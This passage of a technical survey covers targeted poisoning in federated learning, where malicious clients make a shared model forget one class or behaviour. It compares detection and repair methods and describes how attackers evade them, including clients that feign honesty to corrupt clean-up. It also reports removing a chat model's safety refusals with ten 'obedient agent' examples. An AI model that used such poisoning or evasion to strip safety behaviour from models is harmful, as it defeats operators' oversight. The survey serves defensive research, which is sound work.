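A server may also have nothing to compare its results with, so if a model reaches 80% accuracy under attack, its owner may not know that 85% was possible. The owner is even less likely to notice a loss in a minority language or a rare disease, which may have no test set at all. It is reasonable to infer that an attacker would do better by choosing such a behaviour, but no experiment seems to have compared tested and untested behaviours that are otherwise similar.

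### How exposed are deployed systems?

Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021) argue in *Back to the Drawing Board* that research on poisoning assumes far too many malicious clients. Google's Gboard keyboard had about a billion installations, so an attacker with 25% of the clients, a common assumption in research, would need to control 250 million phones.

They consider it realistic for an attacker to corrupt the data on up to 0.1% of devices. For model poisoning, which requires breaking into the device, they put the limit at about 0.01%. For Gboard, that would still be 100,000 phones. At their estimate of $25 per phone, these would cost $2.5 million, not counting the cost of running them undetected.

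The damage that attacks at these shares did under plain averaging is less clear. The paper's introduction gives accuracy drops of 0.1 to 2 points for data poisoning and 3.7 to 10 points for model poisoning, across three datasets. For handwritten characters, however, the results section gives about 5 points for data poisoning instead of 2, and about 2 points for model poisoning instead of 10. With a simple limit on update size, neither kind of attack lowered accuracy by more than about 1 point. Shejwalkar and colleagues attribute much of this robustness to sampling, because most rounds contain no malicious client when the server picks a few dozen clients from thousands.

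Shejwalkar and colleagues' argument is convincing for untargeted attacks on phones, which they set out to study. It doesn't apply directly to attacks on one behaviour, partly because overall accuracy is too coarse a measure. On their dataset with 100 classes, losing one average class completely would lower overall accuracy by less than 1 point, and the defence would still count as successful. They also note that simple label flipping can plant a backdoor despite advanced defences, even though it has no effect as an untargeted attack.

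Sampling also offers less protection when few clients teach the behaviour. Suppose a million phones train a keyboard and 1,000 owners write in a certain dialect. An attacker with 0.01% of the phones controls 100, so the server selects malicious phones a tenth as often as phones that teach the dialect. If only 100 people write in the dialect, the server selects the two groups equally often, although the attacker's share of the federation hasn't changed. A limit on update size would then restrain the phones that teach the dialect as much as the malicious ones.

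But a dialect that scarce may be safe from forgetting because the model might never learn it. With 50 phones per round, the server would select a speaker's phone in only about one round in 200. The most exposed behaviours are probably those found on enough phones for the model to learn them, but on few enough for an attacker to match their number. This is also an inference, because the experiments on forgetting chosen behaviours used much larger shares of malicious clients.

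Shejwalkar and colleagues describe federations of institutions as having between 2 and 100 clients, all of which take part in every round. One dishonest hospital among ten makes up 10% of the federation, a share that many laboratory experiments use. The hospital that teaches the model about a rare disease can help it relearn in every round, but the attacker can also poison it in every round.

They consider model poisoning unlikely here, because contracts bind the members and professionals maintain their systems. An attacker would need lasting access to a bank or hospital, or a member willing to risk legal action. That judgement seems fair for outsiders, but it also depends on trusting every member.

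Data poisoning requires less access, since patients or customers may supply the data. In simulations, it had no effect on such federations, even under plain averaging, because the many honest contributors outweighed the poisoned data. But if only one hospital has data on a disease, no other member can outweigh poisoned records about it. A few hundred bad records might be enough for the attack to work while barely affecting the model's overall accuracy.

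### A ranking of exposed behaviours

Behaviours are ranked as more exposed if an attacker seems to need little influence to remove them and honest training would be slow to repair the loss. The ranking is a judgement based on experiments with different models and proportions of attackers, so neighbouring rows could easily change places.

| Rank | Behaviour | Basis | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
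| 1 | Refusals that a language model learned earlier, when no client has safety data | Measured under attack on models that already refused | Strong for small federations |
| 2 | A class that only a handful of clients teach | Measured under attack, though some of the loss was prevented learning | Fairly strong |
| 3 | An early task that no client still practises | Measured often in ordinary forgetting, seldom under attack | Strong for ordinary forgetting, limited for attacks |
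| 4 | Accuracy for a group that the model can tell apart | Measured under attack as wider gaps in federations and lower accuracy in single learners | Moderate for harm, weak for forgetting |
| 5 | Rare inputs spread across many clients | Measured under attack, with mixed results on group size | Mixed |
| 6 | A skill that nobody tests, such as one language | Inferred | Weak |
| 7 | A class that resembles another | Measured in ordinary forgetting and under attack, but similarity predicts the damage poorly | Weak |
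| 8 | A common class that most clients teach, when the server limits updates | Inferred from untargeted attacks and from quick relearning after label flipping | Moderate evidence of low exposure |

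## How can the loss of one behaviour be detected?

A server can detect the loss of a class by measuring recall on that class after each round and comparing it with earlier rounds. This requires labelled examples of the class, which the server may not have. The server can instead ask clients to run the test or look for suspicious updates, but it can easily mistake an honest client with unusual data for an attacker. Few published defences have been tested against an attack on a single class.

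### Why overall accuracy misses the loss

If a class makes up 1% of the test data and its recall falls from 90% to 30%, overall accuracy falls by only 0.6 percentage points, which an ordinary round of training could also cause. On 10,000 test images, an accuracy of 80% has a standard error of 0.4 points, so the fall is only 1.5 standard errors.

Testing each class separately makes the same loss obvious, but each estimate then depends on fewer examples. If the true recall is p, a test on n examples has a standard error of

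√(p × (1 − p) / n)

At 90% recall, the standard error is 3 percentage points for a test with 100 examples and 6.7 for one with 20. Either test would clearly show a fall of 60 points. A fall of 10 points is more than three standard errors with 100 examples but only 1.5 with 20, so the smaller test would often miss it.

A server that watches many classes will also get false alarms. If it raises an alarm whenever recall is more than two standard errors below the expected level, each unchanged class triggers one about 2% of the time, or about two false alarms a round with 100 classes. With only 20 examples per class, the number is closer to four, because the normal approximation is poor for small samples. Raising the threshold to three standard errors reduces false alarms to about one every five rounds (with 100 examples per class), but the test then misses nearly half of all 10-point falls in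 recall. Alternatively, the server can keep the two-standard-error threshold and retest each suspicious class on fresh examples, which leaves about one false alarm every 24 rounds but needs more labelled data.

This arithmetic assumes that the model's true recall stays constant when nobody attacks. On scarce classes, recall can swing from round to round, so a server also needs to know how much each class's recall normally varies.

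### Tests on the server's own data

Cao, Fang and colleagues (2020), in *FLTrust*, have the server collect a small, clean set of labelled examples, called the root dataset. The server uses it to decide how much to trust each client:

1. The server trains the global model on the root dataset, as a client would, and obtains its own update.
2. It gives each client a trust score, max(0, cosine between the client's update and the server's).
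3. It rescales every client's update to the length of its own.
4. It averages the rescaled updates, weighted by trust.

Cao and colleagues' defence worked well on six datasets with 100 root examples and 20% of clients malicious. Under untargeted attacks, its error rate was at most 4 percentage points higher than that of plain averaging without an attack. Backdoors succeeded at most 3% of the time, compared with 100% under plain averaging on several datasets. But the team didn't test the loss of a single class; their label-flipping attack changed every label.

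An invented example shows why a targeted attack could be harder to stop. Suppose ten classes have gradients of equal length at right angles to one another, and the root dataset covers all ten equally. An honest client with only tenth-class data gets a trust score of 0.32. An attacker that trains normally on the other nine classes and reverses its training on the tenth gets 0.80, because most of its update agrees with the update from the root dataset. After rescaling, the honest client's push towards the tenth class is 0.32 and the attacker's push against it is 0.25, so two attackers would outweigh one honest client. If the root dataset has no examples of the tenth class, the honest client's trust score falls to zero and the attacker's rises to 0.95.

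Real gradients are less tidy than this, but unbalanced root data did weaken the defence in the experiments. When 60% of the CIFAR-10 root examples came from one class, an attack raised the error rate to 63%, compared with 20% when the classes were balanced. At 80%, the model did no better than guessing, even without an attack. Cao and colleagues didn't test root data that left out just one class, which would be the most relevant case here.

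The server could also test recall directly on its root data, but 100 examples spread over 100 classes would include only one per class.

### Tests on the clients' data

Clients together hold far more labelled examples than the server. Andreina, Marson and colleagues (2020), in *BaFFLe*, let them vote on each new global model. One round of voting works like this:

1. The server sends ten randomly chosen clients the new model and about 20 earlier ones that it accepted.
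2. Each client tests the models on its own data. For every class, it calculates how often the model misses examples of that class and how often it wrongly assigns other examples to it.
3. The client works out how these error rates changed from each model to the next. It votes against the new model if the latest change is an outlier compared with the earlier ones.
4. If enough clients vote against the new model, the server discards it and keeps the previous one.

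Comparing each class's changes with its earlier changes accounts for that class's normal variation. It also doesn't require clients to know what the attacker wants.

One experiment by Andreina and colleagues comes close to targeted forgetting. They trained a model on handwritten characters until it was stable, and then a single malicious client tried to make it misclassify an entire class. With a history of 20 models and a threshold of five votes, the clients rejected every poisoned model and no clean ones. With a history of ten models, they missed every attack. On CIFAR-10, where the attack was a backdoor, the clients rejected every poisoned model and 2% to 3% of clean ones. When the server tested the models alone, it rejected 11% to 19% of clean ones.

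These rates come from five runs with three poisoned updates each, so they are imprecise. The attack was also easy to detect, because the malicious client scaled up its update to replace the global model in one round. A slower attack might escape detection, since each slightly damaged model that the clients accept becomes part of the history they use to judge the next one.

Voting also works badly if few clients have examples of the class. If only three clients out of 100 do, a random panel of ten includes at least one of them only 27% of the time, and the panel can never reach the five-vote threshold on direct evidence alone. Other clients might notice side effects, as they did in the CIFAR-10 test, where none of the voters held examples of the backdoor, but a well-confined attack has few side effects. Lowering the threshold would give more weight to the clients that have examples, but it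 would also let a few malicious clients block unpoisoned models.

In *AntiFLipper*, clients instead report how many examples of each class they have and how many the current model gets right. The server pools the reports to estimate the model's accuracy on each class, and then calculates for each client

residual = reported accuracy − accuracy expected from the client's mix of classes

Suppose the model is right on 90% of cars and 40% of ships. A client whose data are 80% ships and 20% cars should then report an accuracy of 50%. If it does, its residual, the difference between reported and expected accuracy, is zero, even though 50% may be far below the average for all clients. A client that relabels its examples will usually report a lower accuracy than expected, because the model still predicts many of the original labels. A second check compares the direction of each client's last-layer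 update with the median.

The experiments had 20 clients, eight of them malicious, and the attackers swapped the labels of all ten CIFAR-10 classes in pairs. With moderately uneven data (α = 1), the method compared well with earlier defences:

| Defence | Attackers caught | Honest clients excluded | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-Krum | 75% | 33% | 60.8% |
| FLAME | 42% | 17% | 56.9% |
| LFighter | 46% | 8% | 59.0% |
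| FLTrust | 92% | 44% | 69.2% |
| AntiFLipper | 100% | 0% | 72.0% |

FLAME groups similar models and adds noise, while LFighter looks for groups in the updates to the output layer. The comparison comes from the developers of the best-performing method, and each figure is an average of only three runs.

Attackers can also lie in their reports by testing the model on their original labels. The direction check still caught all of them at α = 1, but at α = 0.1 the method found only one of 24. When attackers hold most of a class, their reports largely determine the accuracy the server expects on that class, so their residuals look normal. This weakness is serious because targeted forgetting is easiest when the attacker holds much of the data for the class.

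### Inspecting the updates

A server can look for malicious clients without testing the model. The simplest checks, such as Krum, measure the distance between updates, but they are less reliable when clients' data differ. They also assume that an attack makes an update look unusual. *Fairis* (2026) argues that attacks on fairness avoid looking unusual by keeping accuracy normal, and that a defence should measure whatever the attacker is trying to change. The same argument applies to the loss of one class. Robust aggregation rules removed only about half of the damage from BadSampler, whose clients use genuine data.

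Other defences compare directions. In GShield, Sameera K. M. and colleagues use only the gradients of the last layer, where relabelling has its most direct effect. For the first 5 to 15 rounds, the server assumes that every client is honest. It divides the clients into two groups by the similarity of their gradients, treats the larger, denser group as normal, and records the mean μ and spread σ of its similarity scores. In later rounds, it rejects a client if

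|similarity − μ| / σ

is above a threshold.

Sameera K. M. and colleagues tested the method against the relevant attack, in which malicious clients relabel one class. The table shows recall on that class when 25% of clients were malicious and the attack began after five clean rounds. The other defences were Krum, the median, the trimmed mean and FLAME.

| Dataset | GShield | Other defences |
|---|---|---|
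| CIC-Darknet2020 (network traffic) | 76.8% | 0% to 0.2% |
| CSE-CIC-IDS2018 (network traffic) | 83.7% | 53.0% to 59.9% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 92.3% | 80.5% to 88.8% |
| EMNIST digits | 97.9% | 85.0% to 87.3% |

The paper's text attributes the most dramatic network-traffic results to the other dataset, so it is unclear which dataset each of the first two rows describes. The paper also doesn't report recall at the end of the clean rounds. The models needed about 50 rounds to converge, so after five rounds the attack may have prevented learning as much as it caused forgetting. The paper doesn't report how many attackers GShield caught or how many honest clients it rejected.

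An older approach looks at which weights matter most to each client. In FedCPA, Han, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Attack-tolerant Federated Learning via Critical Parameter Analysis*, calculate for every weight

importance = |change during local training × value after training|

Han and colleagues found that honest clients tend to agree on which weights are most and least important, even when their data differ, while poisoned models disrupt both ends of this ranking. The server therefore compares the top and bottom of each client's ranking with those of the other clients, and reduces the influence of clients that don't match. This lowered the success rate of a backdoor on CIFAR-10 from 51.4% to 21.9%. They tested only untargeted attacks and backdoors, and an attacker that trains normally on most classes might disturb the ranking much less.

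A server can also build up evidence over several rounds. AntiFLipper excludes a client only after six warnings, so a single odd update isn't enough to exclude it. This also delays the removal of attackers. AntiFLipper had excluded all of them by round 15 on average when every client took part in each round, and by round 34 when half did. According to *AntiFLipper*, an earlier method called FLDetector uses a client's past updates to predict its next one. An attacker could try to appear consistent by blending its updates across rounds, as OBLIVION does.

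A detector can do better if it learns from examples of the attack, as the filter for language-model adapters described earlier does. To get such examples for targeted forgetting, the server would need to guess in advance which behaviour the attacker will target.

### When the outlier is honest

The main difficulty is that a server may mistake the only client with a rare class for an attacker and, by excluding it, make the model forget the class. Robust aggregation rules already face this problem.

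*AntiFLipper* reports results for a version of the defence in which the server judged clients by their raw accuracy reports, without allowing for their mix of classes. With no attackers and very uneven data (α = 0.1), the server excluded 18.3 of the 20 honest clients on average. The model's accuracy fell to 16.3%, compared with 57.6% with no defence. The exclusions built up over successive rounds, probably because each exclusion made the model worse at that client's classes, so other clients with the same classes then reported low accuracy too.

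GShield may have a similar problem from the start. It assumes that every client is honest during the clean rounds, but it still always divides them into two groups and leaves out the smaller one. The server then learns what normal updates look like without updates from the clients that differ most.

These errors can affect particular groups of people. *A Survey on Group Fairness in Federated Learning* (2024) warns that robust methods may mistake updates from minority groups for attacks. *Fairness in Federated Learning* (2025) adds that a wrongly accused client may lose its reputation, payments and place in future projects. The paper recommends weighing these harms against the risk of missing an attacker.

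A more promising approach is to check whether any mixture of honest data could have produced an update. Sun, Liu and colleagues developed this approach in *FUSE* (2026) for a kind of federated learning that gives more influence to clients for whom the model works badly. Honest updates can be very large in this setting, so an update's size is a poor sign of an attack. The server keeps 20 trusted examples of each class and calculates the update that each class would produce on its own. It then tries to reconstruct each client's update as a weighted sum of these class updates, with no negative weights. The part that it can't reconstruct counts against the client.

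In the invented ten-class example, this correctly casts suspicion on the attacker rather than the holder. The server can reconstruct the holder's update perfectly from the tenth class alone. Reconstructing the attacker's update would require a negative amount of that class, which isn't allowed, so a tenth of the update's squared length remains unexplained.

Across four datasets, Sun and colleagues report that their method rejected between 0% and 9.7% of updates from honest clients with high losses. But all seven of the attacks they tested were untargeted, and an attack on one class would leave a smaller unexplained part. The server also needs trusted examples of every class. The method always rejects as many updates as its quota allows, so it will discard honest ones when there are fewer attackers than the server expected.

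### Voting instead of detecting

Some defences limit the damage without trying to identify attackers. In *CARVY-FL* (Nakada, Nakamura and colleagues, 2026), the server divides the clients into groups, trains a separate model for each group and has the models vote on every prediction. One malicious client can corrupt at most one group. If 14 of 20 models vote for the right class and four for the runner-up, the margin is ten votes. Each corrupted group can reduce the margin by two, so four malicious clients cannot change the result, but a fifth could force a tie.

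This gives a guaranteed minimum accuracy for any number of attackers, whatever they do within their groups. Nakada and colleagues tested 100 clients with two classes each. They used the clients' updates to estimate which ones had similar data, and put those clients in different groups. On handwritten digits, the guaranteed accuracy stayed above 80% with up to five malicious clients, compared with up to two when clients were grouped at random. The only real attacks they tried were backdoors.

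The guarantee provides little assurance about any one class. A guaranteed accuracy of 80% over ten equally common classes could still leave two classes with no protection. Attackers might also manipulate their updates to influence the grouping, and the calculation doesn't account for this.

Voting is a poor choice for a class that few clients have. If three clients have the class, at most three of 20 models can learn it, and the other 17 will usually outvote them. In one of the paper's comparisons, clients with the same classes were grouped together, so only four of 20 models were trained on each class. Accuracy without any attack was 26.7%, compared with 90.2% when the groups were mixed.

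### What secure aggregation hides

Updates can reveal private training data, so some federations use secure aggregation, which lets the server learn only the sum of the updates. In a simple version, each pair of clients agrees on a random number, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts. If their updates are 3 and 5 and the random number is 7, they send 10 and −2. The server can't recover either update, but the total is still 8.

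This rules out every check that compares individual updates, including Krum, FLTrust, GShield, FedCPA and FUSE. It also rules out the grouping step in CARVY-FL, although a server could assign clients to random groups and aggregate each group securely.

Several checks remain possible:

- The server can still test the global model on each class, and clients can vote on it. Andreina and colleagues designed BaFFLe to work this way.
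- Clients can combine their class-by-class test results under the same protection. If 40 clients have five examples each, the server gets a recall estimate with a standard error of about 2 points without learning who holds the class. *AntiFLipper* proposes pooling its reports in this way but doesn't test it.
- The server usually knows who took part in each round. It can compare how recall changed in rounds with and without a given client, much as the network attacker did in the study by Severi and colleagues. This is slow, because many clients take part at once.
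- Clients can prove cryptographically that their updates are within a size limit without revealing them, as in *RoFL*. This limits the force of an attack but not its direction.

### Which defences have faced targeted forgetting?

| Defence | Attacks tested | Evidence on targeted forgetting |
|---|---|---|
| BaFFLe | One whole class misclassified, backdoor | Direct, but the attack was abrupt |
| GShield | One class relabelled | Partial, because the model had only 5 to 15 clean rounds |
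| AntiFLipper | All classes relabelled in pairs | Indirect |
| FLTrust | All labels flipped, other untargeted attacks, backdoors | None in the original tests |
| FedCPA | Untargeted attacks, backdoors | None |
| FUSE | Untargeted attacks | None |
| CARVY-FL | Backdoors | None, though the guarantee covers any attack within a group |

Backdoor results are a poor substitute for tests of targeted forgetting, because a backdoored model can still do well on ordinary examples of every class. Results on untargeted attacks probably overstate how well a defence would work against targeted forgetting, since those attacks disturb much more of the model. No defence in the table seems to have been tested against a slow attack on a class that only a few honest clients have data for.

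### Telling an attack from ordinary forgetting

A confirmed fall in recall may have an innocent cause. The data may have changed, the clients that teach the class may have been absent, or honest training may have eroded it. To tell these apart, the server needs a saved copy of the global model from each round (a checkpoint), a list of who took part, a fixed set of test examples and, if it can see them, the individual updates. It can then investigate in five steps:

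1. Retest the current model and a checkpoint from before the fall on fresh examples of the class. If the difference disappears, the alarm was probably noise.
2. Test both models on old and recent examples. If the earlier checkpoint does well on old examples but badly on recent ones, the data have drifted. If it does well on both and the current model does badly on both, the model has forgotten.
3. Find the rounds in which recall fell and check whether the holders of the class were absent. If so, replay those rounds from the last good checkpoint with the holders included.
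4. Recombine the saved updates from those rounds, leaving out one client at a time, and measure recall each time.
5. Compare any suspicious client with others that have similar data, over several rounds.

The expected results differ by cause:

| Cause | Earlier checkpoint on recent examples | Replay with the missing holders | Replay without one client |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data drift | Poor | Little change | Little change |
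| Absent holders | Good | Recall recovers | Little change |
| Honest training erodes the class | Good | Not applicable if all took part | No client stands out |
| Attack by one client | Good | May recover partly | Recall recovers without the attacker |

The earlier ten-client example shows how the fourth step works. With one malicious client, the average change in the target loss was +0.02. Without that client, it would be −0.067, so the model would improve. Leaving out an honest bystander instead would barely change the average, to +0.017.

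Removing one client at a time can miss attackers who work together. If a second bystander also turns malicious and pushes equally hard, the average rises to +0.095. It is still +0.017 if the server removes either attacker alone, and becomes negative only if the server removes both. It therefore helps to also check each client's own effect, using the sign of the dot product between its update and the gradient of the target loss.

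Under secure aggregation, the server can't recombine individual updates, so it has to ask clients to repeat a round in different subsets. This takes more computation and lets attackers behave honestly the second time. Results also vary between identical training runs, so each subset needs several runs.

Nobody seems to have tested this procedure as a whole, and the causes can overlap. For example, an attacker may wait until the holders are absent, in which case both replays would improve recall. An honest client with wrong labels can produce the same pattern as a malicious one, so the replays can show which update did the damage but not whether anyone intended it.

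## How can a lost behaviour be restored?

The easiest remedy is to exclude the attacker and keep training, but this restores a class only if honest clients still have examples of it. Otherwise, the server needs something it saved earlier, such as an old copy of the model, some examples or the clients' past updates. The amount of work also depends on whether the model has lost the behaviour or only stopped showing it.

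### Does ordinary training heal the loss?

Ordinary training can gradually remove a backdoor. In *Beyond Traditional Threats*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues describe how honest updates dilute a backdoor after the attacker stops, and compare this to catastrophic forgetting. On a traffic-sign dataset, an existing backdoor worked on less than 1% of test images 120 rounds after the attacker planted it.

The backdoor fades because no honest client trains the model to respond to the trigger. A class that no client trains on fades for the same reason. Further rounds won't restore that class and may erode what is left of it.

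Suppose the server in the earlier ten-client example excludes the attacker, leaving nine honest clients. The target loss falls by 0.067 in rounds with the holder and rises by 0.05 in rounds without it. The holder must take part in at least 43% of rounds for the model to improve at the class overall. In practice, the holder's updates grow as the model gets worse at the class, so fewer rounds may be enough.

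Experiments are consistent with this explanation. When Tolpegin and colleagues stopped their label-flipping attack early, recall recovered quickly, but every client in that federation had examples of the attacked class. *Data Poisoning and Leakage Analysis in Federated Learning* (2024) similarly found that poisoning the first 120 of 200 rounds damaged the final model less than poisoning later rounds. But the chat models that had lost their refusals didn't recover them while honest clients trained only on medical questions. A server can speed up recovery by more often selecting clients that have examples of the lost behaviour, as in the defence by Severi and colleagues.

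Ordinary training is also a slow way to remove the attacker's influence. In a *FedUP* experiment, ten rounds without the malicious clients weakened a backdoor but didn't eliminate it. The backdoor weakened more on non-IID data, probably because more varied updates overwrite more of the model. But those updates could also overwrite what the model has learned about a class that few clients hold.

### Has the model erased the behaviour or only suppressed it?

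A model can stop showing a behaviour without losing the knowledge behind it. *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* reports that Llama 2 7B Chat at first responded safely to every harmful request in a standard test. After training on ten examples that recast it as an absolutely obedient agent, it responded safely to none. Training on ten refusals then brought its score back to about 99%. Ten examples seem far too few to teach safety from scratch, which suggests the model had kept the underlying knowledge, although a model that refused everything would also score well on this test.

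A more controlled experiment in the same paper used invented people. The model first learned facts about 100,000 of them and how to answer questions about those facts, then trained on questions about 20,000 new people. Within 150 steps, its accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10%. The researchers then retrained copies of the model on half of the old questions and tested them on the other half. Accuracy was close to 100% for copies taken during those 150 steps, and still 96% for copies taken at the end of training. One person's birthday can't be inferred from another's, so the model must have kept the answers.

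However, the knowledge can disappear later. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, trained small models on an artificial grammar and then fine-tuned them on text that used only some of its rules. The models soon stopped using the missing rules in their own output, but they could still interpret them in text they were given. They lost that ability only after orders of magnitude more training.

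The two kinds of loss also depended differently on the learning rate η:

time until the behaviour stops ∝ 1/η

time until the knowledge erodes ∝ 1/η²

Halving the learning rate therefore doubles the first of the two times and quadruples the second. A server operator who suspects that a behaviour has been lost might gain time by lowering the learning rate while investigating, though nobody seems to have tested this in a federation.

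Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, offer an explanation for why suppressed knowledge can survive. They trained a model on two sets of invented facts, then only on new facts whose answers overlapped with those of one old set. The model's recall of the other old set collapsed, partly recovered without further training on that set, and then slowly and permanently declined.

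In a simplified model, the early updates move the internal representation of every old fact in roughly the same direction:

speed of the shift ≈ −α × average error on the new facts

Here α measures how much structure the facts share. The old facts shift together, so their relative positions survive, but the model can no longer read out the right answers. Once it has learned the new facts, the shift shrinks and the old answers become readable again. Smaller changes that affect each fact differently keep accumulating and cause the permanent loss. When the new answers overlapped with both old sets, the model forgot steadily instead of collapsing suddenly.

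All of these experiments used language models with a single trainer, so it is uncertain how well they apply to an image class that malicious clients have attacked, especially if the attack directly disrupts the features the class depends on. Still, they are a good reason to act early and try a light repair before retraining the whole model.

### What does fast relearning show?

If a model relearns a behaviour unusually fast, it has probably kept some of what it learned the first time. In the experiment with invented people, the test answers couldn't be learned from the training questions. But training on some pictures of ships helps a model recognise others, so even a model that never knew the class would improve. The server needs such a model for comparison to judge whether relearning is unusually fast.

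Zhou (2026), in *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning*, made this comparison with 576 invented facts. One copy of a small language model learned a fact, while another saw the same names and possible answers but never the fact itself. Both copies then trained on unrelated facts, and finally on the original fact. Early in this last stage, the odds of the right answer rose by about 19% more in the copy that had learned the fact before. Relearning a fact took about 18% fewer training updates than learning a completely new one.

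That is a real but modest saving, about 82 updates instead of 100. The forgetting was also partial, because the first copy still gave the right answer somewhat more often before relearning began. The advantage remained after Zhou adjusted for this, but the result comes from one model and doesn't show where or how the model stored the fact.

The number of training steps needed to restore a behaviour can be misleading without a comparison. In *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026), a secret that researchers had edited out of a model came back after one to three steps of training on the secret itself, but the unedited model also needed two steps to reach the same threshold. A probe, a small classifier trained on the model's internal activations, gave better evidence that the secret remained, because it could still detect the secret after the edit.

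Another approach is to leave the answers out of the retraining data. *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (2026) retrained models on paragraphs about a deleted concept that didn't directly answer the test questions. If accuracy recovers anyway, the model had probably suppressed the information, though it might infer some answers from the related text.

Deleted knowledge can return by accident. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) found that it came back after training on sentences with the same form but about different people or things. In *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026), an erased concept could return after training on unrelated data. This training mainly reversed the weight changes that had erased the concept. Clients without examples of the lost class might therefore restore some of it, but this would be luck that the server shouldn't rely on.

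### Returning to an earlier checkpoint

Rollback is the simplest repair. The server tests its saved checkpoints on the lost class, loads the last good one, excludes the attacker and resumes training. Rollback needs only the global model from each round or every few rounds. A model with 11 million weights takes up about 44 megabytes, so 200 checkpoints need about 9 gigabytes.

Keeping old checkpoints adds fairly little privacy risk, because clients have already received these models. But an old checkpoint can still reflect data that somebody has since asked to delete, and anyone who steals two successive checkpoints can calculate the combined update between them.

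The main drawback of a rollback is that it also discards everything the model has learned from honest clients since the checkpoint. Balordi, Stella and colleagues (2025), in *Tackling Federated Unlearning as a Parameter Estimation Problem*, point out that removing one client's contribution from an earlier round invalidates the later rounds that built on it. The server may also not know when the attack began, because tests on the lost class can show when recall fell, but a slow attack may have started earlier.

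*Defending Federated Learning System from Poisoning Attacks via Efficient Unlearning* (Cai, Gu and Lei, 2025) describes a defence that limits this overhead by saving only a sliding window of recent rounds. When accuracy drops sharply, the server excludes the clients it trusts least, rolls back within the window, and uses new updates from the remaining clients to correct the direction of the stored ones. This trigger may miss targeted forgetting, because losing one class may barely change overall accuracy. By the time the server detects the loss, every model in the window may already have lost the class.

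### Retraining on examples or on an old model's answers

Replay keeps the current model and retrains it on real or generated examples of the lost class. Holders still in the federation can supply real examples from their own devices. If they have left, the server must have kept some, which partly defeats the purpose of federated learning. A generator avoids storing the originals, but training it takes computation, and its images may still reveal private details. If it was trained on poisoned data, it may also reproduce the wrong labels, as in the attack by Kang and colleagues.

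Distillation needs only an old checkpoint and suitable inputs, which don't have to be labelled. The server or the clients show the same pictures to the old and current models, and train the current one to minimise

loss on current data + λ × difference between the two models' outputs

To restore a lost class, the second term should cover only that class. Otherwise the model would also copy the old checkpoint's poor outputs on anything learned since. The pictures must include some that resemble the class, because the old model's outputs on pictures of cats carry little information about ships. Balordi and colleagues warn that a distilled model often inherits traces of its teacher's training data, so this method can also bring back the influence of deleted data.

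*Class-wise Balancing Data Replay for Federated Class-Incremental Learning* (Qi, Tang and colleagues, 2025) compared several of these methods in a federation of five clients that learned new classes in stages. The table shows accuracy at α = 0.5, with CIFAR-10 split into three stages, CIFAR-100 into five and TinyImageNet into ten. FedCBDR is the paper's own method.

| Method | How it preserves old classes | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet |
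|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | Nothing | 38.7% | 16.8% | 6.0% |
| FedEWC | Penalty on changing important weights | 39.9% | 20.7% | 6.9% |
| FedLwF | Distillation from the old model | 56.0% | 37.1% | 11.5% |
| TARGET | Synthetic examples and distillation | 44.2% | 33.5% | 10.2% |
| LANDER | Synthetic examples guided by text, and distillation | 53.9% | 47.6% | 15.0% |
| Re-Fed | Stored examples | 53.5% | 38.4% | 15.9% |
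| FedCBDR | Stored examples, balanced across clients | 64.1% | 49.8% | 18.9% |

Distillation did about as well as ordinary stored examples on the first two datasets, and it didn't require keeping old data. The weight penalty added little. These experiments measured how well each method prevented forgetting. They did not test whether the methods could repair a loss, and they did not include an attacker.

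FedCBDR keeps the stored images on the clients. Each client multiplies its image features by random matrices before sending them, and the server uses the disguised features to choose a balanced set of examples across the federation. A malicious client could presumably send false features to influence which examples the server chooses.

The researchers combined replay and distillation to repair Llama 2's refusals. They collected ten harmful instructions and had the earlier, undamaged model write refusals to them. A server that keeps one good checkpoint of a language model can therefore produce repair data without any client's conversations.

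### Removing the attacker's influence

A server can also use federated unlearning to remove the attacker's influence from the model. Cao, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *FedRecover*, proposed a way to do this without the cost of retraining from scratch:

1. During normal training, the server stores every global model and every client's update.
2. After detecting the attackers, it removes them and restarts from the initial model.
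3. In most rounds, it estimates what each remaining client would have sent.
4. It asks clients for real updates in the first and last few rounds, at regular intervals in between, and whenever an estimate looks too large.

The estimate in the third step is

estimated update = stored update + H × (recovered model − stored model)

where H approximates how the client's gradient changes as the weights change. The correction is needed because the client calculated its stored update for a different model. When Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses to Federated Unlearning*, reused stored updates without it, the recovered model misclassified 85% to 90% of handwritten digits.

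In one experiment by Cao and colleagues, 40 malicious clients had planted a backdoor that always worked. FedRecover reduced its success rate to 1% with an overall error rate of 7%, the same as retraining from scratch, but with 88% less work for clients. The proof that the recovered model stays close to a retrained one assumes a strongly convex loss, which neural networks don't have.

FedRecover poses the greatest privacy risk of these remedies, because someone who stole the stored updates could use them to reconstruct clients' private data. It also can't work under secure aggregation, which hides individual updates from the server.

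*FedUP* stores much less. Its method uses only the models that clients sent in the latest round, and gives each weight a score:

score = (average of honest clients − average of malicious clients)² × weight in the global model

In FedUP, the server sets the highest-scoring weights in each main layer to zero, typically about 5% of the layer's weights for non-IID data and 10% for IID data. The remaining clients then train the model for a few rounds to repair the side effects. In a comparison without attackers, FedUP needed 2.7 megabytes of storage, while FedEraser needed 54 megabytes.

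One test used label flipping on non-IID CIFAR-10 data, with six malicious clients out of 20. Recovery reduced the model's accuracy on the attackers' mislabelled data from 37% to 11%, the same level as after full retraining. Overall accuracy fell from 79% to 77%. Recovery took four rounds, while retraining took 75.

These results show that FedUP removes the attackers' labels, but not that it restores a lost class. Each malicious client had relabelled only a tenth of its data, overall accuracy was already high before the repair, and the results don't include recall on the relabelled classes. The method also needs the attackers to be active in the latest round. If they had stopped earlier, their latest models might look honest, and the scores would identify the wrong weights.

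### When attackers corrupt the clean-up

Clean-up methods that need new updates from clients give any undetected attackers another chance to poison the model. In Wang and colleagues' BadUnlearn attack, some malicious clients behave honestly during normal training, so the server keeps them when it removes the other attackers. During the clean-up, they send updates designed to pull the recovered model back towards the poisoned one.

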